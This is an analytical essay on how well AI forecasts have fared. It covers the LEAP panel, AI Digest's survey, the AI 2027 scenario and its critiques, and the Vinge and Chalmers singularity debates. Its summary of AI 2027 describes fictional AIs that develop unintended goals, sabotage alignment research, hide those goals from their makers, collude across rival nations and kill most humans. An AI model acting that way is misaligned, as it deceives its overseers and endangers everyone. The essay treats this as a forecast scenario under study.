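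Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, but still too cautious. In August 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. By the end of 2025, AI had already reached 40% on FrontierMath and 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro.

The panel also forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. The evaluation group METR tracks this figure. Todd says that most people expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached this in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports slightly higher medians of 3.4 hours for the experts and 3.5 for the superforecasters. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, METR published a result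 of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so AI had nearly matched both forecasts with more than seven months left in the year.

A different group did much better in 2025. Around the start of that year, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, analyzed the 421 responses.

| Question | Starting point | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
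|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

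The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but it was helped by OpenAI's announcement, while the survey was open, that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this already beat the median forecast from people who had answered before the announcement, so AI took only weeks to pass the score they had predicted for a year ahead.

The readers' forecasts about risk were less accurate. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models in several areas. OpenAI did so for cybersecurity (median forecast 60%), autonomy (65%), and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons (30%). The average Brier score of these median forecasts was 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. Many readers had not expected AI to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

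Half of AI Digest's readers, an atypical group, expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030. Their optimism does not seem to explain why they forecast well, since Epoch AI found that those who expected this by 2030 forecast no better than those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive if they disagree about how much the tests mean.

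### Who came closest?

Todd compared the main groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. He judged that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He counted the aggressive AI 2027 scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

His overall conclusion is well supported, but the ranking is less secure. In LEAP's first three rounds, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference between superforecasters and experts on 69% of the relevant questions. Superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. By spring 2026 they had caught up, and they expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years before the experts did. Superforecasters had also underestimated AI most in a 2022 tournament, according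 to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18. This is the hardest of his judgments to check, because most of the leaders' boldest predictions aren't due yet. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AGI before January 2029. Todd's rule also gives a wide range of dates for longer forecasts. If the AI Amodei predicted by the end of 2027 took three times as long to arrive, counting from January 2025, it would come at the start of 2034.

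In December 2024, Elon Musk said it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. In spring 2026, most of LEAP's experts still expected AGI to be decades away, so they clearly didn't think this had happened.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he partly expected it to slow down again. He also didn't fully appreciate that benchmark scores can grow exponentially. A score that rises from 2% to 4% in one year would reach 12% four years later if it kept gaining two points a year, but 64% if it kept doubling.

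### From too early to too late

Earlier forecasters of AI made the opposite mistake of expecting advances too soon. Herbert Simon expected a computer chess champion within ten years, but it took forty, and all 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data had dated human-level AI too early. The shift from dates that were too early to dates that were too late was not immediate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written about a year after ChatGPT appeared, looked back at 32 milestones that 352 researchers had dated in the 2016 survey. Its first impression was that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right".

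The old failed forecasts were mostly about human-level AI, while the recent ones were about particular abilities, so the reversal doesn't prove that today's dates for human-level AI are too late. It is still some evidence that they are, because forecasters who repeatedly underestimate how fast particular abilities will arrive may well make the same mistake about human-level AI.

LEAP's experts had not revised their expectations much by spring 2026, a few months before AI apparently solved a Millennium problem. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them when a majority of the panel would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as AI that could outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, and the median date if it did happen was 2050.

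The panel's 50% chance of AGI by 2050 overstates the overall chance, because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. If the chance of that is 80%, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The panel also gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same assumption, or 60% overall. A rough interpolation puts the overall chance at 50% in about 2057.

Some of the institute's other results also need careful interpretation. It first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI that could outcompete any software engineer and discover new cancer cures. The institute corrected this wording after a reader of *Introducing LEAP* objected. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose that description of 2030. An answer of 23% could come from someone who was certain that 23% of panelists would choose it, or from someone who saw a 23% chance that all of them would.

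### Jobs, growth and revenue

Forecasts of AI's wider effects have been more accurate than forecasts of its abilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by late 2026, and there hasn't been one. AI Digest's readers expected public concern about technology to grow more than it did. According to an analysis for Open Philanthropy, participants in an earlier Metaculus tournament underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

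Revenue is the big exception. Most of AI Digest's readers seem to have assumed that the three companies' sales would double or triple in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that they grew almost fivefold. In 2026, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by December, but Todd reports that the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Spending on AI evidently grew much faster than forecasters expected, even though AI had not yet had much effect on the economy as a whole.

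The good record on jobs has also been easy to achieve so far, because a forecaster who always predicts "no large change" will be right every year until a large change comes. LEAP's experts have made a forecast for 2030 that is harder to get right. The median expert expects US white-collar employment to grow by 2%, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued.

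## The AI 2027 scenario and its critics

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over programming in early 2027, improve themselves, and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Its authors put numbers and dates on many of the steps so that people could grade them. By August 2026, they estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in the scenario. One critic found serious faults in the model behind the dates, and others doubt that more capable AI would change the world as quickly as the scenario describes. The boldest claims are about 2027 and later, so nobody can grade them yet.

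### The story and its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its scenario as a best guess about what superhuman AI might look like. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. In August 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario that correctly predicted AI models reasoning in written steps, broad controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Among his coauthors, Eli Lifland is a top-ranked forecaster, Thomas Larsen had worked on AI safety research, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

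The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants acted out how events might unfold, and got comments from more than 100 people.

The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026, AI software is improving 1.5 times as fast with AI's help as it would with human researchers alone. In early 2027, AI comes close to automating all coding, and China steals OpenBrain's best model. An intelligence explosion then leads from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.

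Meanwhile, the AIs develop goals their makers did not intend. Researchers see signs that the AIs are sabotaging alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people want, and someone leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind.

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues developing its AI. Its AIs design successors that share their goals, and people come to rely on them throughout business and government. The US and Chinese AIs arrange a deal that seems to end the arms race, but neither is loyal to humans. In 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, which works even though the company has only a few months to check it.

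The authors considered the race ending more likely. They wrote it first, then added the slowdown ending to show how things could go well from roughly the same starting point. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says they also tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment within two or three months. They gave up because they could not think of a politically realistic way to get a longer pause. The slowdown ending therefore relies on a good deal of luck.

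### The most likely year and the median year

Many critics of *AI 2027* treated its title as the authors' prediction of when superhuman AI would arrive. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year (the mode), and that their median dates, by which they thought there was a 50% chance it would have arrived, were later.

The two can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI these chances of arriving:

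| Year | Chance of arriving that year | Chance of arriving by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 15% | 23% |
| 2028 | 12% | 35% |
| 2029 | 9% | 44% |
| 2030 | 7% | 51% |

The forecaster spreads the remaining 49% thinly over later years and the possibility that superhuman AI never arrives. The forecaster's most likely year is 2027, and the median is 2030. The forecaster will not be very surprised if 2027 ends without superhuman AI, having given that outcome a 77% chance.

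Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when work on the scenario began in early 2024. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives the medians at publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland and Larsen. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, and that everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. The note was accurate, but the authors could have avoided much of the confusion by displaying their medians as prominently as the title.

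### Grading the first year

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by their employer, the AI Futures Project, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each quantity, they estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that actual progress matches the scenario's pace. If AI takes twenty months to reach a level that it reaches in ten in the scenario, the multiplier is 0.5.

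Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. They grouped the predictions into categories and combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Treating all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They rejected those higher figures because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and they cared more about what AI could do with it.

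| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

AI 2027's most obvious miss was on SWE-bench. It predicted that the best score would rise 13 points, from 72% to 85%, but the score rose only 2.5 points, to 74.5%.

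The authors' result for coding depended on which version of their forecast they used. METR had found rapid growth in the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability. The pace was 1.04 times that of a typical run of the authors' 2025 model in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times that of the graph they had originally published, which contained an error. A reader who relied on that graph would have wrongly concluded that AI was well behind the model's schedule.

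Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, was much further behind. A reviewer writing in Second Thoughts argued that it was the most important number in the forecast and that, by the authors' own estimate, it was only 17% of what they had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo say this was mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of what uplift had been at the start of 2025. That makes the 17% a poor measure of how fast uplift was growing, but the reviewer still has a good point, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, and AI was doing less of this than the authors had thought when they wrote it.

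They also used the overall pace to adjust the scenario's dates. In the scenario, the year-long climb to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, 21 months become 32, so the climb would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved the climb to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This kind of adjustment is reasonable for the near future but less reliable for the climb, because a slow start doesn't show how strong the feedback loop will be once AI does most of the research.

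### The later revisions

Six months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate of the pace from 65% to roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures are used and how they are combined. The update also dropped some old predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, and assessed some measures differently, so the increase alone does not show that AI progress sped up.

They judged the story's section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", to be very accurate and its section on mid-2026 to be less accurate. They saw no sign that China had brought its AI projects together under state direction, as it does in the story, and did not think the leading companies had become secure against major criminal hackers and disloyal employees, as OpenBrain does. By one measure, China's best models were about four months behind, fairly close to the six months in the story.

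The biggest error was about public opinion. The team had expected many more people to name AI as an important issue in a survey, but the figure had not risen. They suggested that they might have picked the wrong measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. A reader objected that this impression came from the sort of people they talk to. One author agreed that, without other evidence, people should trust the survey more than the team's impressions. Kurzweil faced the same temptation to grade leniently when he assessed his own predictions. Here a reader could challenge it because the team had named the survey in advance.

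The authors moved their own dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The table below gives median dates. In it, "strong AGI" means AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Larsen |
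|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| Spring 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change in spring 2026 mainly to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo now thought the length of task that AI could complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he cut his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one.

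In August the authors added a forecast based on coding uplift, which they preferred. An uplift of 1 means no help from AI, so they assumed that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

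The forecast date for the automated coder depends heavily on the estimate of today's uplift. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study it thought was biased downward. Starting from 1.04 would delay the date to about spring 2030. In surveys, Anthropic's employees had estimated an uplift of 4. Combining that estimate with the 3.5-month doubling time derived from the same surveys brings the date forward to around mid-2027.

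Kokotajlo was encouraged that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and task length all gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs to all three, and the authors acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced such choices. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three separate groups had made the forecasts.

The forecasters also clarified that their dates now assume AI development goes as fast as technically possible. If governments slow it down, a late arrival won't count against the forecasts, so they will be harder to grade.

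### FutureSearch's assessment

The forecasting company FutureSearch helped with the original timeline forecasts and gave later dates than the authors. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of its forecasters says the scenario once felt far-fetched, but finds an "unnerving number of parallels" with events of the following year. In the scenario, an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious security flaws, and that this ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic gave only about 40 organizations access to the model, much as the scenario's fictional company, OpenBrain, keeps its most dangerous model from the public in January 2027.

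Other parallels are looser. In the story, people sympathetic to AI safety lose their influence or their jobs at OpenBrain. FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms. Both involve distrust of people who worry about safety, but a strict grader would not say the Pentagon's decision fulfilled the prediction. FutureSearch acknowledges that it has no way to measure how many details of a story were right. It also notes that China, which plays a major part in the scenario, had been mostly absent.

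The parallels changed FutureSearch's forecast only a little. It moved its median date for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031 and still thought the scenario's date of March 2027 was unlikely. AI 2027's authors moved toward FutureSearch's later dates during 2025 and away from them again in 2026. FutureSearch, the most cautious group at the start, changed its forecast the least over those twelve months, though nobody yet knows whose date is most accurate.

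### titotal's critique of the timeline model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), the most detailed criticism of the forecasts behind the scenario. It examines only the model for when superhuman coders would arrive. In the simpler version of that model, the forecasters extend the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete to estimate when it will reach the length they think a superhuman coder needs.

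The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.65. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. Ray Solomonoff's argument about speed uses the same mathematics, but with faster acceleration.

On that curve, AI can complete tasks of any length before the end of 2029, however short the tasks it can complete today. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting task length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which makes AI 60 billion times less capable by this measure. The most likely date for superhuman coders stayed in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. If a forecast depends so little on what AI can do now, its choice of curve needs a very good justification, and titotal thought there was none.

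titotal also ran the model backward. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022 thanks to help from AI, while one of the forecasters had estimated 3% to 30%. A more complicated version of the model seemed to use a curve fitted to scores on a research benchmark, but the code actually used the forecasters' own guesses. And the graph that the authors had been sharing did not come from the model at all.

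Titotal drew six defensible curves through METR's data, which had only 11 points. The resulting dates for superhuman coders range from 2026 to never. Two of the curves fit the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the task length for AI is infinite on one and a few months on the other.

Kokotajlo and Lifland thanked titotal, corrected several mistakes and paid a $500 reward. They first replied that the criticisms would not move their overall median much, then edited the reply to say that the criticisms might. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* reports the effect of fixing all the problems that titotal and another critic had found, along with a few that Kokotajlo and Lifland had found themselves. With Lifland's inputs, the simpler model's median date for superhuman coders moved from August 2027 to November 2029. One bug that titotal had identified accounted for nine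 months of that change. The chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

They continued to defend the accelerating curve. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit on task length, and that it could reach that point in a finite time only if growth were faster than exponential. They also argued that planning, noticing mistakes and recovering from them matter more as tasks get longer. An AI that had learned to do these things well enough to complete a thousand-year task would, on this view, find a two-thousand-year task only slightly harder.

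This is a good argument that growth will eventually accelerate, but it doesn't show when, or whether each doubling should be 10% or 2% faster. The August 2026 update comes close to conceding this. It says it is unclear what task length corresponds to an automated coder, and that disagreements about acceleration can lead to vastly different predictions. It lists both among the reasons for relying more on uplift.

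titotal's broader complaint was that people were making life decisions based on a "shoddy" model. Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that people can't avoid such judgments. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AI will be able to do legal work, and a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. titotal preferred plans that would work out tolerably under many different futures. Lifland mostly agreed, but pointed out that choosing such plans still requires a rough idea of how likely each future is.

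In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the critique but thinks titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. Matching past data is a weak test because so many curves can do it. For the same reason, the multiplier of 1.04 in the first year's grading does little to support the model.

### AI as normal technology

Twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology* by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue instead that AI will change society gradually because people and organizations need time to adopt it. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that could become superintelligent and act on its own. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

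In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found hardly any. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then drafted a statement of common ground, and the others revised it until they could all agree. Asterisk published it that November.

Both sides accepted that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be one if someone built and deployed it within the next decade. They thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still sometimes fail to book a flight in 2029. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

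They still disagreed about what would hold AI back. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expected progress to accelerate sharply once AI automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that strong AGI could not be developed in a laboratory alone, because AI would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could advance. They expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, but acknowledged that they were more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself recursively.

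This is useful because it identifies a crux, a question whose answer would change one side's mind. It also shows why the first year of grading could not settle the dispute. If both camps expect rising benchmark scores and slow adoption until AI research is automated, those outcomes do little to favor one camp over the other.

At least one expectation the two camps shared was too cautious. They thought AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but it was already doing so in mathematics by late 2026. They had also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though Kokotajlo's team agreed "only barely". By August 2026, as one reader observed, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI at least as good as top experts at almost every cognitive task was less than two and a half years away.

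In November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan developed their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They sort views of AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many heads of AI companies, and some of their strongest critics, take AI's power seriously but neglect the obstacles. Defenders of existing institutions do the opposite. The essay argues for taking both seriously and announces a new research organization, STABL, to do so.

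Their example is medicine. People who expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon may forget that clinical trials take years, and those who point this out may not go on to the useful question of how to make trials faster without making them unsafe. Kapoor and colleagues also want evidence about whether AI can improve itself recursively, which they had earlier admitted could prove them wrong.

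The essay's argument about obstacles applies only partly to *AI 2027*. The feedback loop in the story runs mostly inside one company, where there are no patients and few regulators, so slow adoption elsewhere would not stop it. The argument is stronger against the part of the story set in 2028 to 2030, when AI builds a new industrial economy within a couple of years. *AI 2027* assumes that competition between countries would push the usual obstacles aside.

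### What the detail costs

Each detail in a scenario gives graders something to check but makes the whole scenario less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Lifland thinks the goals that the AIs develop in AI 2027 had perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of being right, and the authors chose those goals because they could not think of anything more likely.

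Choosing the most likely event at every point causes a different problem, because the most plausible-looking story is too uneventful. Lifland gives the example of a bizarre event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the more likely outcome will never include one, yet the chance of at least one over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more strange events, even though critics would have mocked each one.

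AI 2027 should be judged by the details its main argument depends on, so not every wrong detail refutes the scenario and not every right one supports its ending. The scenario could still hold if a different country stole the model or the AI used a different weapon, but not if AI wrote nearly all code and barely sped up research.

That link remains untested in December 2026. In the scenario, AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 and automates coding within months after that. Researchers still cannot reliably measure the speedup, as the range of uplift estimates shows. Automated coding should be easier to recognize, and most of the authors' forecasts for it fall between 2027 and the early 2030s.

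AI 2027 predicts that superintelligence will follow about a year after AI automates coding, a claim that can't be tested until coding is automated. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for this interval was about one year and Lifland's about two. If several years pass after AI automates coding without superintelligence, the central claim will have failed even if the scenario's dates for coding were nearly right. David Thorstad's case against the singularity, discussed in a later section, gives reasons to expect that outcome.

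The claim about misalignment is harder to test. In the story, the AIs hide their goals until people can no longer stop them, so an absence of obvious trouble would not refute it. Researchers can look for the earlier stage, in which AIs sabotage alignment work and people notice. AI 2027 places that stage in 2027 as well.

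## Two invited symposia on the singularity, 1998 and 2012

People can examine the reasoning behind claims such as those in *AI 2027* before the outcomes are known. Organizers tried this in 1998 and again in 2012 by inviting critics to respond to a single text about the singularity and having its author reply. In 1998, Vernor Vinge softened his claim that the future would be unknowable and did not defend his views about speed. In 2012, David Chalmers defended a numbered argument, but by his own count fewer than half of the outright skeptics engaged with it in detail.

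### Thirteen comments on Vinge

By 1998, people interested in the future had discussed the singularity in thousands of conversations. The economist Robin Hanson thought these had hardly tested the idea, because they rarely stayed on one topic for long. He therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version alone, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Michael Nielsen, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Hanson. I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky were among those who did not. *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998) describes the format: comments of up to 1,500 words, a written reply from Vinge, and two weeks of open discussion on an email list.

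Several critics disputed Vinge's claim that the world after the singularity would be "unknowable". Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly, whereas people can, and already know a good deal about minds unlike their own. Bostrom suggested predicting a superintelligence's behavior from the values its makers gave it. Nielsen pointed out that an uncertain future is still partly predictable, since the laws of physics and the limits of computation rule some things out.

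Hanson's objection about speed has held up better. People often imagine an engineer that makes itself 1% smarter, then uses its extra intelligence to do the same again sooner. This leads to an explosion only if the engineer's speed grows faster than the difficulty of each step. Suppose the first step takes a year and a 1% smarter engineer works 1% faster. If every step is equally hard, infinitely many steps take a total of 101 years. But if each step is 1% harder than the last, the two effects cancel out, and the engineer improves by a steady 1% a year.

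Hanson thought improvements usually get harder, because people make the easiest ones first. For decades, computers had made engineers more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because chips had become harder to design. Another commentator, Max More, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because he thought very fast minds would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and organizations.

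In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that progress after that would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He still felt that the stronger claim was right but admitted he had no "killer argument" for it.

Vinge also described how he might be wrong. Under what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power then adds the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so a millionfold improvement, about 20 doublings, adds only 20 times that amount. Vinge suggested watching how people built large systems. He would bet on the Counterpoint if they kept engineering software that behaved in fully determined ways. If they turned to less predictable, more biological methods,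 he thought the singularity was probably coming and the most powerful systems might resemble animals within ten or fifteen years.

This was one of the few checkable statements in the discussion, and it has held up well, though the change took somewhat longer than Vinge guessed. Today's leading AI systems learn from data, and their developers cannot fully predict what they will do.

### The argument about timing

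In a post called *Singularity* (1998), Hanson tried to move the discussion to timing. Most people would accept that superhuman AI might appear and transform the world at some point in the next billion years. Vinge's claim was radical because he expected such AI within decades and the transformation within a few years after that. Hanson understood Vinge's reason to be that faster processors produce faster progress. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. He also objected that computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress.

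Hanson published posts from the open discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), and they include a reasonable answer to the second problem. Hal Finney argued that computers might still supply too small a share of the world's thinking to matter, and that this could change within a few decades. Hanson replied that if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current rate, the economy might double every two years. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but he was not sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

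In his answer, *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998), Vinge distinguished a hard (very fast) takeoff, a soft (slow) takeoff and no singularity at all. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff from networks of many small processors. The second most likely was no singularity, because people would never learn to manage such complex software. He gave no probabilities or dates, so nobody can grade his ranking.

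Hanson gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge had a concept specific enough to hold everyone's attention. He now concluded that Vinge only meant there would be big changes once superhumans existed, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about how soon or how fast. Hanson's conclusion fairly explains why the debate stalled, though it is a little harsh, since Vinge had warned beforehand that he might be slow and "not very dialogue-like" (reported in Hanson 1998, *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*). Yudkowsky had already told Hanson that people needed a specific model whose assumptions they could challenge.

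Yudkowsky had published one possible model, a version of Ray Solomonoff's argument in which computers design faster computers. Hanson objected that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast hardware improved. He also doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers would halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that the passage was meant to illustrate positive feedback, not to make a technical argument for it.

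Yudkowsky thought he could have a superhuman AI running within five years if he had computing power equal to a human brain's and the help of a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He never got a project of that size, so this forecast can't be graded either.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers supplied the kind of explicit assumptions that the 1998 discussion had lacked. In his 2010 paper, "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

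1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within further decades.

It follows that there will be AI++ within centuries. Chalmers chose long time limits to make the premises easier to defend. He also added the words "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest or a ban. An unsolvable design problem does not count, because it would mean the systems lack that ability. If anything could count as a defeater, his conclusion would be true by definition.

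Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Critics such as Hubert Dreyfus had denied that the brain follows rules as a conventional program does. Chalmers replies that his argument doesn't require it to, because an artificial system could use whatever processes the brain uses. He also defines intelligence purely in terms of behavior, which lets him set aside whether a simulated brain would be conscious. His other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

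The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. People can usually improve a program, a learning algorithm or a process of artificial evolution. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible. Simulating a brain isn't clearly extendible either, since a more exact copy of a person is no smarter than the person. A critic could reject the premise by arguing that humans are already at a peak of intelligence, or that people can build minds as good as their own but no better. Chalmers finds both claims unlikely.

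Brain simulation therefore supports the first premise but not the second. Chalmers fills this gap by arguing that simulated brains would help researchers find an extendible method. The gap has mattered less than it might have, because developers went straight to machine learning, one of the extendible methods he listed.

The third premise restates Good's reasoning as a mathematical induction. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount, which Chalmers calls δ. If every such machine can create another that is at least δ more intelligent than itself, repeating the step will eventually produce superintelligence. For example, if δ is 10% and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, reaching it takes 49 generations, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107.

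This works only if greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption that Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. He admits that it might fail. If the first gain were 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the gains would continue forever but never add up to more than about 21%. His main evidence against this is that small differences in ability between people can have large effects. Alan Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. The example is suggestive, but it concerns one exceptional person and is little evidence of whether the next step would be as productive.

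The induction also leaves out speed. If each of those 49 generations took two years, the process would take 98 years, longer than "within decades" suggests. To address this, Chalmers further assumes that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the brain.

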